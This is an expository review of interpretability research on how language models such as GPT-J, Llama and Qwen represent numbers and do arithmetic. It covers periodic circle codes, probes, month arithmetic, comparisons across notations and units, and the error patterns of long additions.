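Kantamneni and Tegmark found that in GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of both operands to the last token. The feed-forward blocks in layers 14 to 18 then produce a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into logits. At some layers, a nine-term helix for a+b preserves more of the last token's effect on the answer than 27 principal components do.

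The researchers also found that about 4,600 neurons, or 1% of the total, are enough for GPT-J to solve 80% of the problems when the rest are fixed at their average values. They modeled the input to each of these neurons as a sum of linear and periodic terms in a, b and a+b. When they replaced the real inputs with the modeled values, GPT-J kept roughly 75% of its performance. The periodic terms in a and b dominate up to layer 18, after which those in a+b dominate.

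What they couldn't find is the multiplication itself. It is possible in principle, because

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4

and a few neurons with a curved response can approximate a square. But other methods would leave the same helix for the sum. An attention head that averages the points for 36 and 59 on the circle with period 10 gets a point at 270 degrees, halfway between 216 and 324. Doubling that angle gives 540 degrees, which is the angle of the sum. Some small transformers trained on modular addition work with half-angles like this, in what researchers call the Pizza algorithm. A table of digit pairs could also write its results onto a circle. The evidence for a helix of the sum in GPT-J is therefore much stronger than the evidence for how the model computes it.

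The case is weaker still in Llama 3.1 8B, where the helix for the operands works well but the helix for the sum recovers less of the effect at the last token. Kantamneni and Tegmark think this model may use additional methods, perhaps because its feed-forward blocks have a different design.

To investigate why a model would use circles, they also tested addition along a straight line. They fit a line to GPT-J's vectors for the numbers from 0 to 99 after the first layer, with an R² of 0.997, and added numbers by adding their positions along it. For sums below 100, this gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time. The line's low accuracy is expected from its precision. An R² of 0.997 over this range means a typical error of 1.6 per operand and 2.2 for the sum, so the sum's error is below 0.5, and rounds to the right answer, only about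 18% of the time.

They compare GPT-J's choice to people's preference for decimal digits over slide rules. Their test rules out this line as the only means of adding, but the line would still work well for estimating the sum. With a typical error of 2.2, the estimate would be less than 5 off about 97% of the time, so the line and a correct last digit would together give the right answer in nearly every case.

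### Exact values in the token vectors

If circles make a rough code exact, a probe that looks for circles should recover exact numbers. Kadlčík and colleagues built one for the vectors that Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models assign to the tokens 0 to 999, before any layer has processed them. For a token vector x, the probe scores each candidate number m by

score(m) = (W₁ s(m)) · (W₂ x)

Here s(m) is a fixed list of sines and cosines of m, and the probe learns the matrices W₁ and W₂. Its answer is the m with the highest score. Since s(m) comes from a formula, the probe can also score numbers that weren't used to fit it. In each of 20 rounds, the researchers held back a different twentieth of the numbers for testing, and the probe chose its answer from all 1,000.

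The probe was almost perfectly accurate for most models and clearly better than probes that predicted the value or its logarithm with one weighted sum. Its accuracy was 0 on random vectors and on real vectors in shuffled order, so its success comes from a pattern in the vectors rather than from its own flexibility.

Kadlčík and colleagues see this as contradicting Zhu and colleagues' claim that models encode numbers linearly. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because each score is a weighted sum of the entries of x.

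The exception was OLMo 2 32B. Its token vectors show little of the wave pattern, and the probe read them poorly. Yet it got only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong, compared with 0.24% and 0.01% for Llama 3 8B. So a model can add accurately without the pattern this probe detects in token vectors, though OLMo 2 32B might still form circles in later layers.

In the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the probe misread four numbers: 0, 4, 977 and 999. The researchers adjusted the vectors of these four tokens until the probe read them correctly, without training the model on arithmetic. The error rate fell from 17.6% to 13.0% on additions involving them, and from 8.5% to 7.7% on multiplications. This is direct evidence, though from only four tokens, that the pattern helps the model.

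Their survey of ordinary errors is less clear. Of the four misread numbers, only the number 4 could be an operand in their additions. It appears in 0.4% of the problems, yet 4.6% of the errors involved a misread operand. There was no such excess in subtraction, where misread operands appear in about 0.6% of the problems and 0.4% of the errors.

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling the Mechanisms of Manipulating Numbers in Language Models*, applied the same kind of probe to the layers of six models. They replaced the numbers in word problems, dates, diagnostic codes and recipes with random integers, then tried to read those integers from the models' activations. In most cases, the probes were right more than 90% of the time on numbers they had not been fitted to. The poor results came mainly from the first and last layers.

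In three models, a probe trained on every layer except one in the middle could decode numbers from that layer with 95% to 100% accuracy. The format therefore changes little across most layers, mainly because the residual stream carries it from one layer to the next.

The probes also worked on numbers longer than one token. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, Štefánik and colleagues could read a long number's second-to-last token at its last token with 99% accuracy. For 5678, which is split into 567 and 8, both tokens would then be available at the 8. Accuracy fell quickly for earlier tokens and was close to zero five tokens back.

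They then probed Llama 3.2 3B for the answers to calculations. The average error of the readings shrank from layer to layer. This could mean that the model first estimated the answer and then refined it, or that the readings became exactly right in more cases while the rest came no closer.

In 94% of the divisions the model got wrong, the correct answer was readable in some earlier layer. Some of these hits could be luck, because there were so many layers to check. Deleting layers gave stronger evidence that the model had lost a correct result. Removing any one of the three layers where the correct answer most often disappeared reduced division errors by 27% to 64%.

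### Six months after August

Language models also represent months and weekdays on circles, with December next to January. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B works out which month comes six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 into February. It could in principle have rotated halfway around the circle of months.

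Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy suggests that it doesn't add months by rotating around the month circle. If it did, four months after November would be as easy as four months after January. The model was always right when the answer fell within the same year, but only 55% of the time when the answer fell past December.

To find where the calculation happens, the researchers trained a small set of directions for each variable, such as the starting month, so that swapping the activations along them between two questions would change the answer as if only that variable had changed. Just before the feed-forward block in layer 18, they could swap the starting month and the number of months separately at the last token. Just after it, they could swap the result. The same held for weekdays and hours of the day. The answer's circle of months or weekdays didn't appear at that token until layers 22 to 25,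 too late to have produced the result.

The most telling experiments move activations between tasks:

- From addition to months: with the result of 6+8 in place of its own, a question about months tends to produce "February". At layer 18, this worked about as often as the model answers such questions correctly by itself.
- From months to addition: with the result of "six months after August", an addition problem tends to produce 14. It never produces a month.

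In the second experiment, questions whose sums lead to the same month, such as 3 and 15 for March, also produced different numbers in the addition problem. For questions that the model got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the transplant still produced the correct sum 63% of the time. In those cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into the right month, which is June for a sum of 30.

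These results are stronger evidence than an ordinary swap with trained directions. Training searches for directions that make a swap work, which partly explains success within one task. But Feucht and colleagues trained the directions for each task separately, without rewarding transfer between tasks.

Oddly, the transplants raised the probability of 114 as well as 14, sometimes making 114 the more likely answer. Circles whose periods all divide 100 cannot distinguish 14 from 114. Questions about months never require a hundreds digit, so the transplanted activation may contain no information about it.

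### The circles and neurons behind the sum

The model does this calculation using circles for numbers rather than for months. Feucht and colleagues fit probes for every period from 1 to 150 on plain additions, and could reliably read the sum on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. They then used these probes to steer the model's answers to questions about months, weekdays and hours. For "four months after March", where the sum is 3 + 4 = 7, they moved the activation to the points for 6, and the answer shifted from July towards June.

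The steering worked in all the tasks, but only after they enlarged the circles tenfold. Levy and Geva similarly had to enlarge their edits to digit circles.

Weekdays fit the account less well, because the model doesn't seem to number them from Monday as 1. The transplant results made sense only with Monday as 5, while steering worked best with Saturday as 0. The researchers say they don't understand this numbering.

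Layer 18's contribution to addition comes mostly from 28 neurons, 0.2% of the block. Switching them off reduced accuracy on additions from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the block reduced it only to 86%. Each of the 28 neurons' responses repeats with one of the six periods as the sum increases, and the neuron writes to the circle with that same period. Switching off only the two neurons that distinguish odd from even sums moved probability from the right answer to its immediate neighbours, as expected from the table of gaps above.

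These neurons show how Llama could multiply. A neuron in Llama 3.1 8B takes two weighted sums of the residual stream, where one in GPT-J takes a single sum. It passes one of the two through a non-linear function and multiplies the results. In one neuron, the first sum responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the second when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. If we treat both responses as waves, their product is

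cos(2πa/5) · cos(2π(b − 1)/5) = ½ cos(2π(a + b − 1)/5) + ½ cos(2π(a − b + 1)/5)

The first term depends only on a + b, the sum the model has to compute. The second depends on a − b and interferes with the first. If another neuron has both waves shifted by a quarter turn, subtracting its output cancels the second term and leaves the first, which is again the formula for adding angles.

The same neuron would also fit the description of a table entry, "multiple of 5 plus remainder 1", much like the feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" in Haiku. Rotation and table lookup may therefore be two descriptions of one mechanism, but the evidence is incomplete. About 17 of the 28 neurons split the operands between their two sums in questions about hours, weekdays and months, but none do in plain additions, where both sums respond to both operands.

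### Why different models have the same periods

The periods 2, 5 and 10 appear in models with different designs and training data. Štefánik and colleagues compared the token vectors for numbers in eight models and found that the same 63 waves, out of about 500 possible ones, were the strongest in all of them. The vectors for ordinary words showed no such agreement. Feucht and colleagues cite several papers for the six periods they found, including *Convergent Evolution* (2026) by Fu, Zhou and colleagues, on how different language models learn similar representations of numbers.

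Models could agree because they learn from similar text. Feucht and colleagues cite papers that trace the shapes of concepts to statistics of the training data, including *Symmetry in Language Statistics Shapes the Geometry of Model Representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026).

A short calculation shows how a symmetry can produce a circle. Suppose the similarity s between the contexts of two months depends only on how many steps apart they are around the year, in either direction. Then for every month i,

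Σⱼ s(i − j) · cos(2πj/12) = λ cos(2πi/12)

with the same λ each time, and the sine satisfies the same equation. The main patterns in the table of similarities are therefore waves around the year. A model that compresses the table into a few dimensions keeps the strongest waves. If similarity falls off smoothly with distance, these include the cosine and sine with period 12, which together place the months on a circle.

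Numbers don't wrap around, so their periodic codes need a further explanation. If similarity depended only on the difference between two numbers and fell off smoothly, long waves would dominate. A strong wave with period 10 requires text in which 36 has something in common with 46 that it doesn't share with 41. Decimal notation makes that likely, since writers treat round numbers and prices ending in 9 specially, but this explanation is a conjecture.

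### Leading digits

Some properties of numbers don't fit on these circles. For example, "starts with 95" holds for 95, 950 to 959, and 9500 to 9599. The gap between these ranges grows about ten times longer each time, so the property has no period. A sum of waves could still reproduce it over a limited range, but would need a great many carefully balanced waves.

The pattern of leading digits repeats at regular intervals on a logarithmic scale. The base-10 logarithms of 95, 950 and 9500 are 1.978, 2.978 and 3.978, so all three numbers fall at the same point on a circular slide rule that goes round once for each factor of ten. A log code or a digit code could therefore represent leading digits more easily than a helix with evenly spaced numbers.

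This matters when an answer takes more than one token. For 5678+1234, Llama 3 has to write 691 before it writes 2. Circles with periods up to 100 identify the final 12 but not the 69 at the front. To find the 69, the model would need longer periods, a precise estimate of size, or another method. The experiments on GPT-J and the additions in Llama 3.1 8B involved only single-token answers, where this difficulty doesn't arise.

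### A model without the sum's remainder

Barman, Naim and Asher (October 2026) raise a different doubt in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*. They trained Llama 3.2 1B further on additions of numbers with up to 15 digits, until it solved 94% of new problems of that kind. They then gave it sums of two numbers below 1000 and fit linear probes for remainders at the position where the answer begins. They also tested a second version, whose extra training supplied each operand's position on circles with periods of 10, 100 and so on as an additional input, and rewarded activations that reflected the structure of the answer.

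| Remainder | Guessing | Ordinary training | With extra number training |
|---|---|---|---|
| First operand, divided by 10 | 10% | 87.0% | 99.6% |
| Second operand, divided by 10 | 10% | 98.1% | 99.8% |
| Sum, divided by 2 | 50% | 62.5% | 100% |
| Sum, divided by 5 | 20% | 25.4% | 95.8% |
| Sum, divided by 10 | 10% | 12.7% | 84.8% |
| Sum, divided by 100 | 1% | 1.4% | 9.6% |

After ordinary training, the last digits of both operands are easy to read, but the last digit of the sum can be read barely better than chance. If the Clock algorithm had already run by that point, the sum's remainders should have been present.

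The timing may explain this. In Llama 3.1 8B, the sum appears only after the feed-forward block in layer 18, and before that the same position contains the separate operands. Barman and colleagues do not name the layer they probed, so it may have come before the addition. The tokenizer may also explain the result. About half of these sums have four digits, and for 1234 the model first writes 123, which does not require the final 4. Probing every layer, using only sums below 1000, would show whether this model adds without circles.

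Their second version shows that readable remainders aren't enough for a general method of addition. When the numbers had one or two more digits than any in training, it solved 27% of the problems, while the ordinary version solved 0.1%. With three or four extra digits, it solved 0.1% and the ordinary version solved none.

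## Comparing quantities

A rough scale can't supply the exact digits needed to add two numbers, but their order along it is enough to decide which is larger. Comparison is therefore the fairest test of whether a model uses a value code or a log code.

Comparing two numbers a and b would also be easy for a transformer, because attention can subtract log codes as easily as it adds them. The result is proportional to ln a − ln b, so its sign shows which number is larger. Suppose each number has a typical error of 1.5%, about the best that the probes on Llama 2 and Mistral 7B could have achieved. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the sign would be right about 79% of the time for 570 and 580, and about 99% of the time for 570 and 600.

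A model that compared numbers by their place on a scale would find close pairs harder. It would also do equally well in any notation, because 570 and 5.7 × 10² have the same place on the scale. Levy and Geva's findings on Llama 3 8B count against the first prediction, since the model did worst on pairs that differed in the hundreds digit.

### Human effects in small models

Psychologists have long used comparison to study how people represent size. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (2026) describes an influential model in which people store numbers as digits, as words and as magnitudes on a mental number line, and use the magnitudes to estimate and compare. The evidence is that people compare 1 and 9 faster than 1 and 2 (the distance effect), and 1 and 2 faster than 8 and 9 (the size effect). A logarithmic number line would explain both effects, because 1 and 9 are further apart on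 it than 1 and 2, which are further apart than 8 and 9.

In *Numeric Magnitude Comparison Effects in Large Language Models*, Shah, Marupudi and colleagues (2023) looked for these effects in six models with 110 to 140 million parameters, including BERT and GPT-2. They measured how similar the models' activation vectors were for the numbers 1 to 9, written as digits and as words. They assumed that two numbers are harder to compare the more similar their vectors are, and didn't ask the models to make any comparisons.

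The average similarity fell almost in a straight line as the distance between the numbers grew, with an average R² of 0.95. For the size effect, the R² was 0.84 with digits and between 0.5 and 0.6 with words. But the size test is flawed because Shah and colleagues averaged over all pairs with the same smaller number, and those pairs are closer together when the smaller number is larger. Pairs whose smaller number is 1 are 4.5 apart on average, while the only pair whose smaller number is 8 is 8 and 9. Similarity would therefore rise with the smaller number even if the numbers were evenly spaced on a line, and the R² would be 1.

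A more direct test gave a weaker result. When Shah and colleagues arranged the nine numbers on a line according to their similarities, the numbers' positions had an average correlation of only 0.56 with their logarithms. The numbers 2 and 9 were furthest from their expected positions.

The effects become difficult to find in the answers of larger models. *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that when GPT-3 was asked directly which of two numbers was larger, its confidence in the right answer was too high for any distance effect to show.

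### How GPT-2 finds a later year

In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) studied how the 12-layer GPT-2 small compares years. They used prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next two digits should be above 32. Their score was the total probability the model gave to later years minus the total it gave to all others. GPT-2 small scored 81.7%.

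They then replaced the start year with 01 along selected connections in the model to see which ones mattered. Seven attention heads copy the start year to the last token, and the feed-forward blocks in layers 8 to 11 use it to raise the scores of later years. GPT-2 still scored 72.7% when only these parts received the true start year, but scored −36.6% when only these parts received 01.

This task requires more than a number line and a linear readout. If each candidate year y had the score y − s, where s is the start year, the term −s would be the same for every candidate. It would not affect the probabilities, and the model would always favour 99. The cutoff has to move with s, which requires neurons with thresholds. No single neuron can move the cutoff, because each neuron adds a fixed pattern of scores and only the strength varies with s. Together, the ten most important neurons in the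 layer 10 block produce a rough cutoff.

GPT-2 has something like a number line for the start year. The activations at the last token lie along a curve in order of year. But the score hardly changed when Hanna and colleagues removed the dimensions that contain this curve, and it fell only to 64.7% when they removed all the linearly readable information about the year from the heads' output. One explanation, which they can't rule out, is that the heads pass on the year and the feed-forward blocks act as a lookup table, having memorised which years come after it.

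The parts of GPT-2 that Hanna and colleagues identified are better described as a way to continue a rising range than as a general way to compare numbers. GPT-2 uses most of them for price ranges and rising lists of numbers, where they work well. It also uses them for "ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", and wrongly predicts a later year. For "1732 is smaller than 17", it uses other parts and repeats 32.

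### The same size in two notations

Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, tested the prediction about notation with questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" They generated 11,200 pairs of numbers with two to nine digits and wrote one number in each pair in scientific notation. They tested seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, including two that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its larger R1 model.

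When both numbers were in the same notation, the models made no errors. With mixed notation and one worked example in the prompt, they averaged 57% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini scored 94% and 92%.

Yuchi and colleagues also fitted a linear classifier to predict which number was larger from the activations at the end of the question. The table compares the classifier's accuracy with the models' own accuracy in answering, before and after fine-tuning on the same kind of question. In the last column, fine-tuning also rewarded activations from which a classifier could read the right answer.

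| Model | Classifier | Own answers | After fine-tuning | With the classifier's loss added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 95.6% | 57.8% | 86.7% | 89.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 97.4% | 64.2% | 84.1% | 95.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 98.4% | 50.8% | 94.4% | 94.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 94.8% | 55.1% | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 96.4% | 50.0% | 95.7% | 99.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 93.5% | 53.4% | 87.8% | 90.3% |
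| Qwen3 8B | 98.9% | 70.0% | 96.2% | 99.0% |
| Average | 96.4% | 57.3% | 91.6% | 94.8% |

The gap between the first two columns exaggerates how much information the models fail to use, because the classifier learned from 8,000 pairs while the models saw only one example. Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B hardly compared the numbers and almost always gave the second one. When Yuchi and colleagues swapped the two numbers in the example, Llama 2 7B switched to giving the first. With five examples whose answers alternated between the two positions, this bias disappeared in both models and accuracy improved. Comparing the classifier with the fine-tuned models is fairer because both learned from the same pairs. The average gap is then about 5 points instead of 39.

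The classifier's success also doesn't prove that the models have already compared the numbers. If the last token contains both sizes, a weighted sum can subtract one from the other. To check, Yuchi and colleagues fitted other probes to read either the size of each number separately or the ratio between them. In four of the seven models, the classifier was much more accurate on close pairs than either kind of probe, so those four probably compare the numbers before answering.

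### How precise and how general the sizes are

In Mistral 7B's best layer, a single probe fitted to both ordinary numerals and scientific notation had a median error of 2.3%, but probes fitted to one notation worked poorly on the other. A probe fitted only to ordinary numerals reached an R² of 0.56 on scientific notation, and one fitted only to scientific notation reached 0.34 on ordinary numerals. As with Zhu and colleagues' mixed lengths, the digit count alone should give about 0.99, so neither probe predicted even the length properly in the other notation. The activations contain a direction that works for both notations, but finding it requires fitting the probe to both.

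Comparing the separate readings worked no better than guessing when the two numbers were within about 15% of each other. Mistral 7B's median error at its best layer was 2.3%. If errors follow a bell curve, readings with that error should put numbers 15% apart in the right order nearly every time, so Mistral's figure may not be typical of the seven models. That figure also comes from questions in a fixed format. For numbers in scientific papers, the median error rose to 19%, and the R² was 0.51.

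The 3.22-point gain in the last column of the table is the difference between two kinds of fine-tuning, although the paper's abstract describes it as a gain over the base models. About half of it comes from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which improved by 11 points. Llama 2 7B barely changed, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct got slightly worse. With 1,600 test questions, changes this small could be due to chance.

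Yuchi and colleagues conclude that better internal knowledge leads to better answers. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because the added loss rewards the model for representing the answer itself, namely which number is larger. Rewarding an accurate representation of each number's size didn't help. They suggest these representations were already accurate enough.

### Numbers with units

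When two quantities have different units, the one with the larger number can be the smaller quantity, as in "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda et al., 2026) tested models on questions like this about lengths and weights in metric and imperial units, with numbers from 0.001 to 10,000. The models were five base models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and two Qwen3 models trained to follow instructions.

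If r₁ and r₂ are the numbers and s₁ and s₂ are the sizes of their units, the answer is the sign of

M = (log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s₁ − log s₂)

For 110 cm and 1.2 m, with logarithms to base 10, M is 1.96 − 2 = −0.04, so 1.2 m is larger. Adding log r and log s for each quantity first, which puts both on a common scale, and then subtracting gives the same M. Units can be converted this way on a slide rule, because changing centimetres to metres is a multiplication. If a model kept every term exact, the order of these steps would not affect its answers.

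All seven models were accurate when M was far from zero and much less accurate when it was close to zero. A noisy common scale would produce this result, but its errors would be random. To test whether the errors were random, Sasaki and colleagues tried to predict how strongly each model favoured one answer, measured by the difference between the average log-probabilities of the two answers. The table shows how much of the variation different cues explained in Qwen3 4B Base on metric lengths. Pairs count as close if M is between −0.2 and 0.2, which means the quantities differ by a factor of less than about 1.6.

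| Cues | R², all pairs | R², close pairs |
|---|---|---|
| M | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| Each quantity's size on a common scale | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| Exact differences in log r and log s | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| Only which number and which unit is larger | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| The same differences in coarse steps | 0.84 | 0.75 |

The result for close pairs matters most. In these pairs, which number is larger and which unit is larger together account for 76% of the variation in the model's preference, so its errors are far from random. The results for all pairs are less informative because the successful cues change in steps, while M is included only as a linear term. If the model's preference levels off once one quantity is clearly larger, stepped cues will fit better than a linear term, however the model makes the comparison.

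However, the models can't be relying only on which number is larger and which unit is larger. A length of 1 m is longer than 5 cm but shorter than 5000 cm, even though the metre is the larger unit and the centimetre side has the larger number in both comparisons. The models usually get such pairs right when M is far from zero, so they must also represent roughly how much larger the number and the unit are.

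### Swapping the number and the unit

Sasaki and colleagues then tested whether the models use these differences. They trained two sets of directions in the activations, one for the difference between the numbers and one for the difference between the units. They took the number part from one question and the unit part from another, inserted both into a third question, and checked whether the model gave the answer that the formula for M predicts. In the four layers of Qwen3 4B Base they list figures for, the model gave the predicted answer in about 88% to 96% of cases, with chance at 50%.

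Directions trained for the two quantities' sizes on a common scale also did better than chance, but not as well. The ranking was the same in the other models tested and for the other units. This is good evidence that the models compare number with number and unit with unit.

The test favours that account somewhat, because Sasaki and colleagues compared the methods at the last token of the second unit, where swapping the number and unit differences had worked best. A model could place the first quantity on a common scale earlier, at the first unit, and this comparison would not detect it. In a preliminary experiment at the same token, they also decoded M much more accurately than the plain difference in metres, so the model has at least partly combined the number and the unit there. They acknowledge that their methods don't identify a unique mechanism.

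If this account is right, the models lose accuracy because they reduce the differences to coarse steps before combining them. A model that writes out its reasoning can avoid this. For example, given 4.597 cm and 46.431 mm, Qwen3 4B Thinking first converts 4.597 cm to 45.97 mm and then only has to compare two numbers in the same unit.

### Missing, imprecise or unused

In the seven open models, a probe can read a number's size in both notations, so most of the failures with mixed notation seem to come from the models not using the size they represent. Yuchi and colleagues fine-tuned the models by training small additions to their attention weights, with three passes through 8,000 examples, and average accuracy rose from 57% to 92%. Such brief training is more likely to teach a model to use sizes it already represents than to compute them from nothing, though it could also have taught a shortcut,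 such as comparing the exponent with the number of digits.

Cacioli found a similar gap between representation and use. He asked Llama 3 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct to compare expressions such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Llama could tell quantities apart when they differed by about 20%, a threshold within the human range, but Mistral's answers didn't show this pattern. Both models did no better than chance when comparing durations or distances, even though their activations placed these on a logarithmic scale. Sasaki and colleagues' models compared lengths well, so the chance-level results may depend on the models or on how Cacioli asked the question.

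He also pushed Llama's activations along the direction of a probe for log n. In early layers, this affected comparisons about four times as much as pushing along random directions. In later layers, where the logarithmic scale was clearest, it had hardly more effect than a random push. That could mean the later layers don't use the scale, but he fitted probes with 4,096 weights to only 26 numbers, so the probes' directions may be wrong.

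Imprecision matters mainly when two numbers are close. When the numbers were in different notations and within about 7% of each other, the smaller models did little better than guessing, even with five examples, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini got 75% to 85% right. The smaller models made no errors when both numbers were in the same notation. The digits probably provide the precision that the scale lacks, but only when the model can match them place by place, as with 570 and 580.

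## What mistakes in addition and multiplication show

A model that compares two numbers on a rough scale makes mistakes when the numbers are close. Each method of adding also produces characteristic errors, so wrong answers are evidence about how a model calculates, even for commercial models whose activations outsiders can't record.

| Method | Wrong answers to 36+59 | Pattern over many sums |
|---|---|---|
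| Estimate only | 93, 94, 96 | Near misses spread around the right answer |
| Estimate and a correct last digit | 85, 105 | Misses of exactly 10 |
| Column addition, forgotten carry | 85 | One digit too low by 1 |
| Column addition, misaligned operands | 419 (from 360+59) | Answers of the wrong size |

Zhou and colleagues trained a network on addition from random starting weights, and its wrong answers were all off by 1 or 2, as if it had only estimated the sums. Llama 3 8B's errors were mostly multiples of 10 or 100. But an error of 10 is ambiguous, because a model that answers 85 instead of 95 could have estimated too low or forgotten a carry.

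### Misses of ten in short sums

Kantamneni and Tegmark distinguished between these explanations for GPT-J's errors. GPT-J gets 19.5% of two-digit additions wrong, and more than half of its wrong answers are still numbers. Of these numbers, 45.7% were exactly 10 too low and 27.9% were exactly 10 too high. If forgotten carries had caused the low answers, the operands' last digits would add up to 10 or more in all of those problems, compared with 45% of all possible digit pairs. But they found that such pairs were not significantly more common in those problems than in GPT-J's other errors, so forgotten carries can't be the main cause.

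They trace the errors to the final scores instead. The scores rise and fall with a period of 10, so 85 and 105 also score highly when the answer is 95. The scores also tend to fall as the numbers get larger, which would explain why wrong answers are more often too low than too high. This supports the idea that the model combines an exact last digit with something less precise. It doesn't show whether the less precise part is an estimate along a line or a circle with a period of 100, because both separate 95 from 105 only weakly.

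Errors look different in a model that writes its answer one digit at a time. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, tested the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B on 319,972 additions with totals below 1000, and it got 3,329 (1.04%) wrong. All but one of the wrong answers had the wrong hundreds digit, 66% had the wrong tens digit, and 16% had the wrong last digit.

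An estimate could still explain this, even though it should get the hundreds digit right before anything else. When the sum is close to a multiple of 100, a small error in the estimate can change the first digit. For 327+471 = 798, an estimate of 801 would start the answer with 8. If the model then worked out the other two digits correctly, it would write 898, so an error of 3 in the estimate would become an error of 100 in the answer. Column addition could also produce 898, by wrongly carrying from the tens column, where 2+7 is 9.

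### Long additions in commercial models

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) studied such errors in much longer sums. They gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 100 additions at each length from 1 to 100 digits, with both operands the same length. Accuracy fell far below 100% as the numbers grew, and most models already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits.

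The prompt asked for only the answer. Only an extra version of Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code, and it did much better. Its remaining errors came from not running code or from miscopying the result. Bie and colleagues call the models reasoning models but don't state their thinking settings, so some may have worked through the sum in hidden steps before answering. An error could come from those steps rather than from a single pass through the network. Even without hidden steps, a 50-digit answer takes many passes, and each pass can use the digits already written.

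Two kinds of error account for most of the wrong answers:

- *Misaligned operands*: the answer starts like the sum with one operand shifted by up to ten places. For 555555+123456, the right answer is 679011. Shifting the first operand by one place gives 5555550+123456 = 5679006, so an answer that starts with 567900 counts. At least six digits must match, which would happen by chance in only about 0.002% of answers.
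- *Borderline carries*: the first wrong digit is off by 1, and the next column to the right adds up to 9 or 10, including any carry into it. In 5678+1234, the hundreds column is 6+2+1 = 9. An answer that starts with 7 instead of 6 therefore counts, because the model has carried when it shouldn't have.

| Model | Errors of these two kinds | Digits per token | Usual shift when misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
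| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | up to 3 | 3 places |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | up to 3 | 3 places |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | up to 3 | in either direction |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | 1 | 1 place |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% | 1 | 1 place |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% | 1 | 1 place |

Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were borderline carries, while most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were misalignments. More than a third of GPT-5's errors fit neither description. Some models also produced runaway answers, which were at least 50% longer than the correct answer and sometimes thousands of digits long.

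Misalignment is good evidence that the models match digits by their place, since no error in estimating a sum's size would reproduce six digits of a shifted sum. It also suggests that an estimate of the total doesn't control how these answers begin. In the example above, even an estimate off by 1% would have given the correct first digit, 6, instead of 5. But matching digits by place doesn't require adding columns from right to left. A model that writes the answer from left to right also has to pair digits by place, and it could shift one operand in the process.

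### The link to token length

GPT-5 was more accurate when the operands' length was a multiple of three. Its tokenizer splits a number into groups of three digits from the left, so at other lengths the last token has only one or two digits. The rate of misalignment also rose and fell every three digits in GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1. Anthropic hasn't published the tokenizer for Claude Opus 4.1, but Bie and colleagues inferred from its interface's token counts that it uses three-digit tokens. They found no such pattern in the Gemini models or Gemma 3, which appear to tokenize numbers one digit at a time.

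The pattern fits Singh and Strouse's finding that commas, which force the tokenizer to group digits from the right, make GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more accurate. It doesn't explain how a short token causes a shift, though. Both operands had the same length, so the tokenizer split them at the same places and their tokens lined up. The answer's tokens may not line up with the operands' tokens if the sum has an extra digit, but that can also happen when the operands' length is a multiple of three.

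The models that read single digits made more misalignment errors in total than those that read longer tokens. Bie and colleagues therefore suggest that three-digit tokens reduce these errors and that mixing token lengths cancels part of the benefit. The models differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't confirm either claim.

### Why borderline carries don't prove column addition

Bie and colleagues found that errors were much more common at column sums of 9 and 10 than at other sums. If the models added column by column and sometimes omitted the carry, errors should be about as common at 17 as at 10. Instead, the models seem not to determine reliably whether the digits to the right are large enough to produce a carry.

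An estimate would produce this kind of uncertainty, as Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, argue. To write the first digit of 5678+1234, a model has to know whether 678+234 reaches 1000. The total is 912, or 0.912 of the amount needed. Wen and colleagues call this ratio the carry potential, Φ, and the correct carry is Φ rounded down to a whole number. They propose that the model rounds down a noisy version instead:

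carry = ⌊Φ + ε⌋

where ε follows a bell curve with a typical size of σ. The carry is wrong when the noise moves Φ across a whole number.

When two numbers are added, this account covers the same cases as the definition of a borderline carry, namely those where Φ is within about 0.1 of the threshold. If the next column adds up to 9, Φ lies between 0.9 and 1, and if it adds up to 10, between 1 and 1.1.

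Wen and colleagues tested the idea on Qwen3-4B with sums of three ten-digit numbers. They started the model's reply for it so that it had to write the answer immediately. At the fifth digit of the answer, 657 of 705 errors were off by 1. Across all digits, errors were common when Φ was near a whole number and rare when it was near the midpoint between two whole numbers, such as 0.5 or 1.5. The best fit had σ = 0.05 and an R² of 0.80. Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B gave similar curves.

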